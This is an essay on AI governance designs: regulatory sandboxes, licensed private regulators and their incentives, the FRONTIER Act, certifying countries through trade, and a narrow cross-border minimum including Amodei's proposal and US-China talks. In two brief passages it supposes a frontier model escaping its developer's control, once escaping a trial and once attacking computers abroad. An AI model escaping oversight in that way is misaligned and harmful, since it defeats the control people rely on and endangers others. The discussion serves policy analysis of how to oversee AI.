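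Governments that review each other's requests for exemptions from a common rule may not be neutral. Those with domestic AI companies might approve each other's exemptions as favors or reject a good idea that would help a rival. Governments could reduce this problem by accepting stricter national rules without a vote. A more basic obstacle is that no common AI rule exists for countries to depart from.

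Regulatory sandboxes apply a similar idea to companies. In a sandbox, a company tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act required every member state to set up at least one sandbox by August 2026. A participant that follows its agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act for breaking its rules, but remains liable for harm to others. The regulator can stop the test if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce, and must report each year on what it has learned.

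A regulatory sandbox mainly helps the company and the regulator find out what an unclear rule requires before the product reaches the market. Such uncertainty probably caused some of the delays that GovAI counted. But the EU's sandboxes do little to test alternative rules, because the AI Act's requirements still apply inside them. In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in 2025, would go further by letting companies apply to have federal rules waived for two years at a time. The waivers could produce more evidence about which rules are unnecessary, if someone measures what happens when a company stops following them.

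Regulatory sandboxes suit products whose failures stay small, such as hiring software that a company tests on a few hundred applications. A frontier model is hard to confine to a trial, especially if it might escape its developer's control. Countries might also attract companies by running lenient sandboxes, although the good-faith condition and liability for harm limit how much those companies could gain.

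### Licensed private regulators

Variation can also come from private regulators. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would decide what AI companies must achieve, such as keeping certain accidents below a given rate, and license private firms to regulate them. Every company would have to hire one of these firms, which would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the government's goal. The government would check the results and revoke the licenses of firms that failed.

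Licensing several private regulators could reduce shared error within a single country. If three regulators use different tests, an unsafe model that passes one set may fail another. Licensing could also reduce lock-in, since a private regulator can change its methods without waiting for a legislature. If several governments licensed the same regulator, an AI company could use it in all those countries even if their laws differed.

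The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Bullock expects this in Illinois, where developers will pay their own auditors and the law includes no licensing system. He thinks auditors will compete to cause their clients the least trouble, restrained by little except the possibility of a lawsuit after something goes wrong. Hashim reports that Anthropic's October draft would have let evaluators certify themselves, which would make the problem worse.

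A hypothetical example illustrates how strong government supervision would have to be. Suppose a regulator charges a developer 10 a year. A thorough check costs the regulator 6 and a cursory one costs 1, so a cursory check saves it 5. One developer in ten has a serious flaw that only a thorough check would find, and the government rechecks one developer in five. A careless regulator then has a 2 percent chance each year of being caught over any one client. The penalty must exceed 250, or 25 years of that client's fees, to make thorough checks the cheaper choice. If the government rechecks every developer, a penalty above 50 is enough.

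A government therefore needs its own experts to recheck the work, even though private regulation is partly meant to make up for the government's lack of experts. *Both eyes open* adds that if regulators are rewarded only for catching unsafe behavior, developers may learn to adjust to how hard their regulator looks, which gives the regulator little reason to look harder. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found.

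The FRONTIER Act is the closest that Congress has come to this design. A verifier must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't suppress a bad one. The government can order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This protection may be justified, because few firms would take the work if one mistake could cost them billions. But it removes the threat of lawsuits, which Bullock thinks is the restraint Illinois will mainly rely on, so the system would depend almost entirely on how well the government supervised the verifiers.

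Hadfield and Clark's proposal also requires a government to specify the outcome it wants. The test in the FRONTIER Act is whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about the same model if one expects it to speed up medical research and the other doubts that it will. A developer could then find a lenient verifier without anyone acting dishonestly.

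### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose oversight systems met an international standard. Each country could decide how to meet the standard. For example, one might employ government inspectors, while another might license private auditors.

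Certified countries would enforce the standard through trade. They could refuse imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, and could stop exporting specialized chips to it. A developer would then gain little by moving to a country with weak oversight, because it would have trouble training a model there and selling its products. The proposal borrows from the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that assesses countries' controls on money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks elsewhere are wary of dealing with listed countries, so governments often change their laws to get off the lists.

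Of the designs discussed here, this one addresses regulatory arbitrage between countries most directly. It would work best against a small country that wanted to become a regulatory haven. It would be harder to apply to the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers. Refusing to certify either would require other members to restrict trade with one of the world's largest economies, so the organization would be under great pressure to certify both. It could become lenient as a result, and a lenient certificate might be worse than none because other countries would be less vigilant.

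Tracing AI through a supply chain would also be difficult, because a customs officer can't tell whether the engineers who designed a washing machine used an uncertified model. Trade measures do little about open-weight models that people download, and the proposal covers only civilian AI. Either the United States or China could probably block it by refusing to join, and American lawyers might argue that the import bans break trade rules. Still, a group of willing countries could start by assessing one another and publishing the results, which requires no trade measures.

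### A narrow minimum for harms that cross borders

A smaller agreement would cover only dangers that a failure in one country can create for all the others. It might require developers to protect model weights from theft, control how they use their most capable models internally, and warn other governments about serious failures. Countries could keep their own rules on hiring software and synthetic images.

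*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a national law that could serve as a model. It calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His proposal would give the government much more control than Anthropic's October draft, which would have required officials to persuade a court before stopping a model. The new proposal also covers training and internal use, which market-access rules mostly do not.

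The waiting period might make one country hesitate to act alone. A developer that reached two such steps in a year would wait four to six months in total. That could be most of the lead in cyber capabilities that Epoch AI estimates closed models have over open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese. Chinese developers would have no obligation to wait and could use the time to catch up. The waiting developer would probably lose less ground than this suggests, because it could keep working with its older models while it waited. But even a smaller loss would give American opponents of the plan a strong argument.

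The plan has powerful supporters and opponents at home. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture". He has a point, because large developers can afford outside testing more easily than new rivals can. But this is a better argument for limiting the duties to the largest developers, and for having the government rather than the companies write the tests, than for having no tests.

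The United States and China have begun to discuss AI but have agreed on very little that would bind a developer. Axios reported that the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents after a summit in September 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

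These accounts describe no common tests, limits on training or ways to check compliance, so they do not amount to a common minimum. The incident channel is the most practical part. If an American model escaped its developer's control and began attacking computers abroad, China would want to know at once, and the United States would want the same warning from China. Each government could act on a warning without trusting the other's laboratories or agreeing on how to regulate them. But a government might stay silent if a report would embarrass it or reveal how capable its models are, and the channel would not require developers to prevent incidents.

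Limits on training would do more to prevent accidents, but each country would need evidence that the other was keeping to them. The evaluators Amodei proposes placing inside American laboratories could produce some of that evidence. China would have to believe their reports, and the United States would want evaluators it trusted in Chinese laboratories. Neither government has publicly offered such an arrangement.
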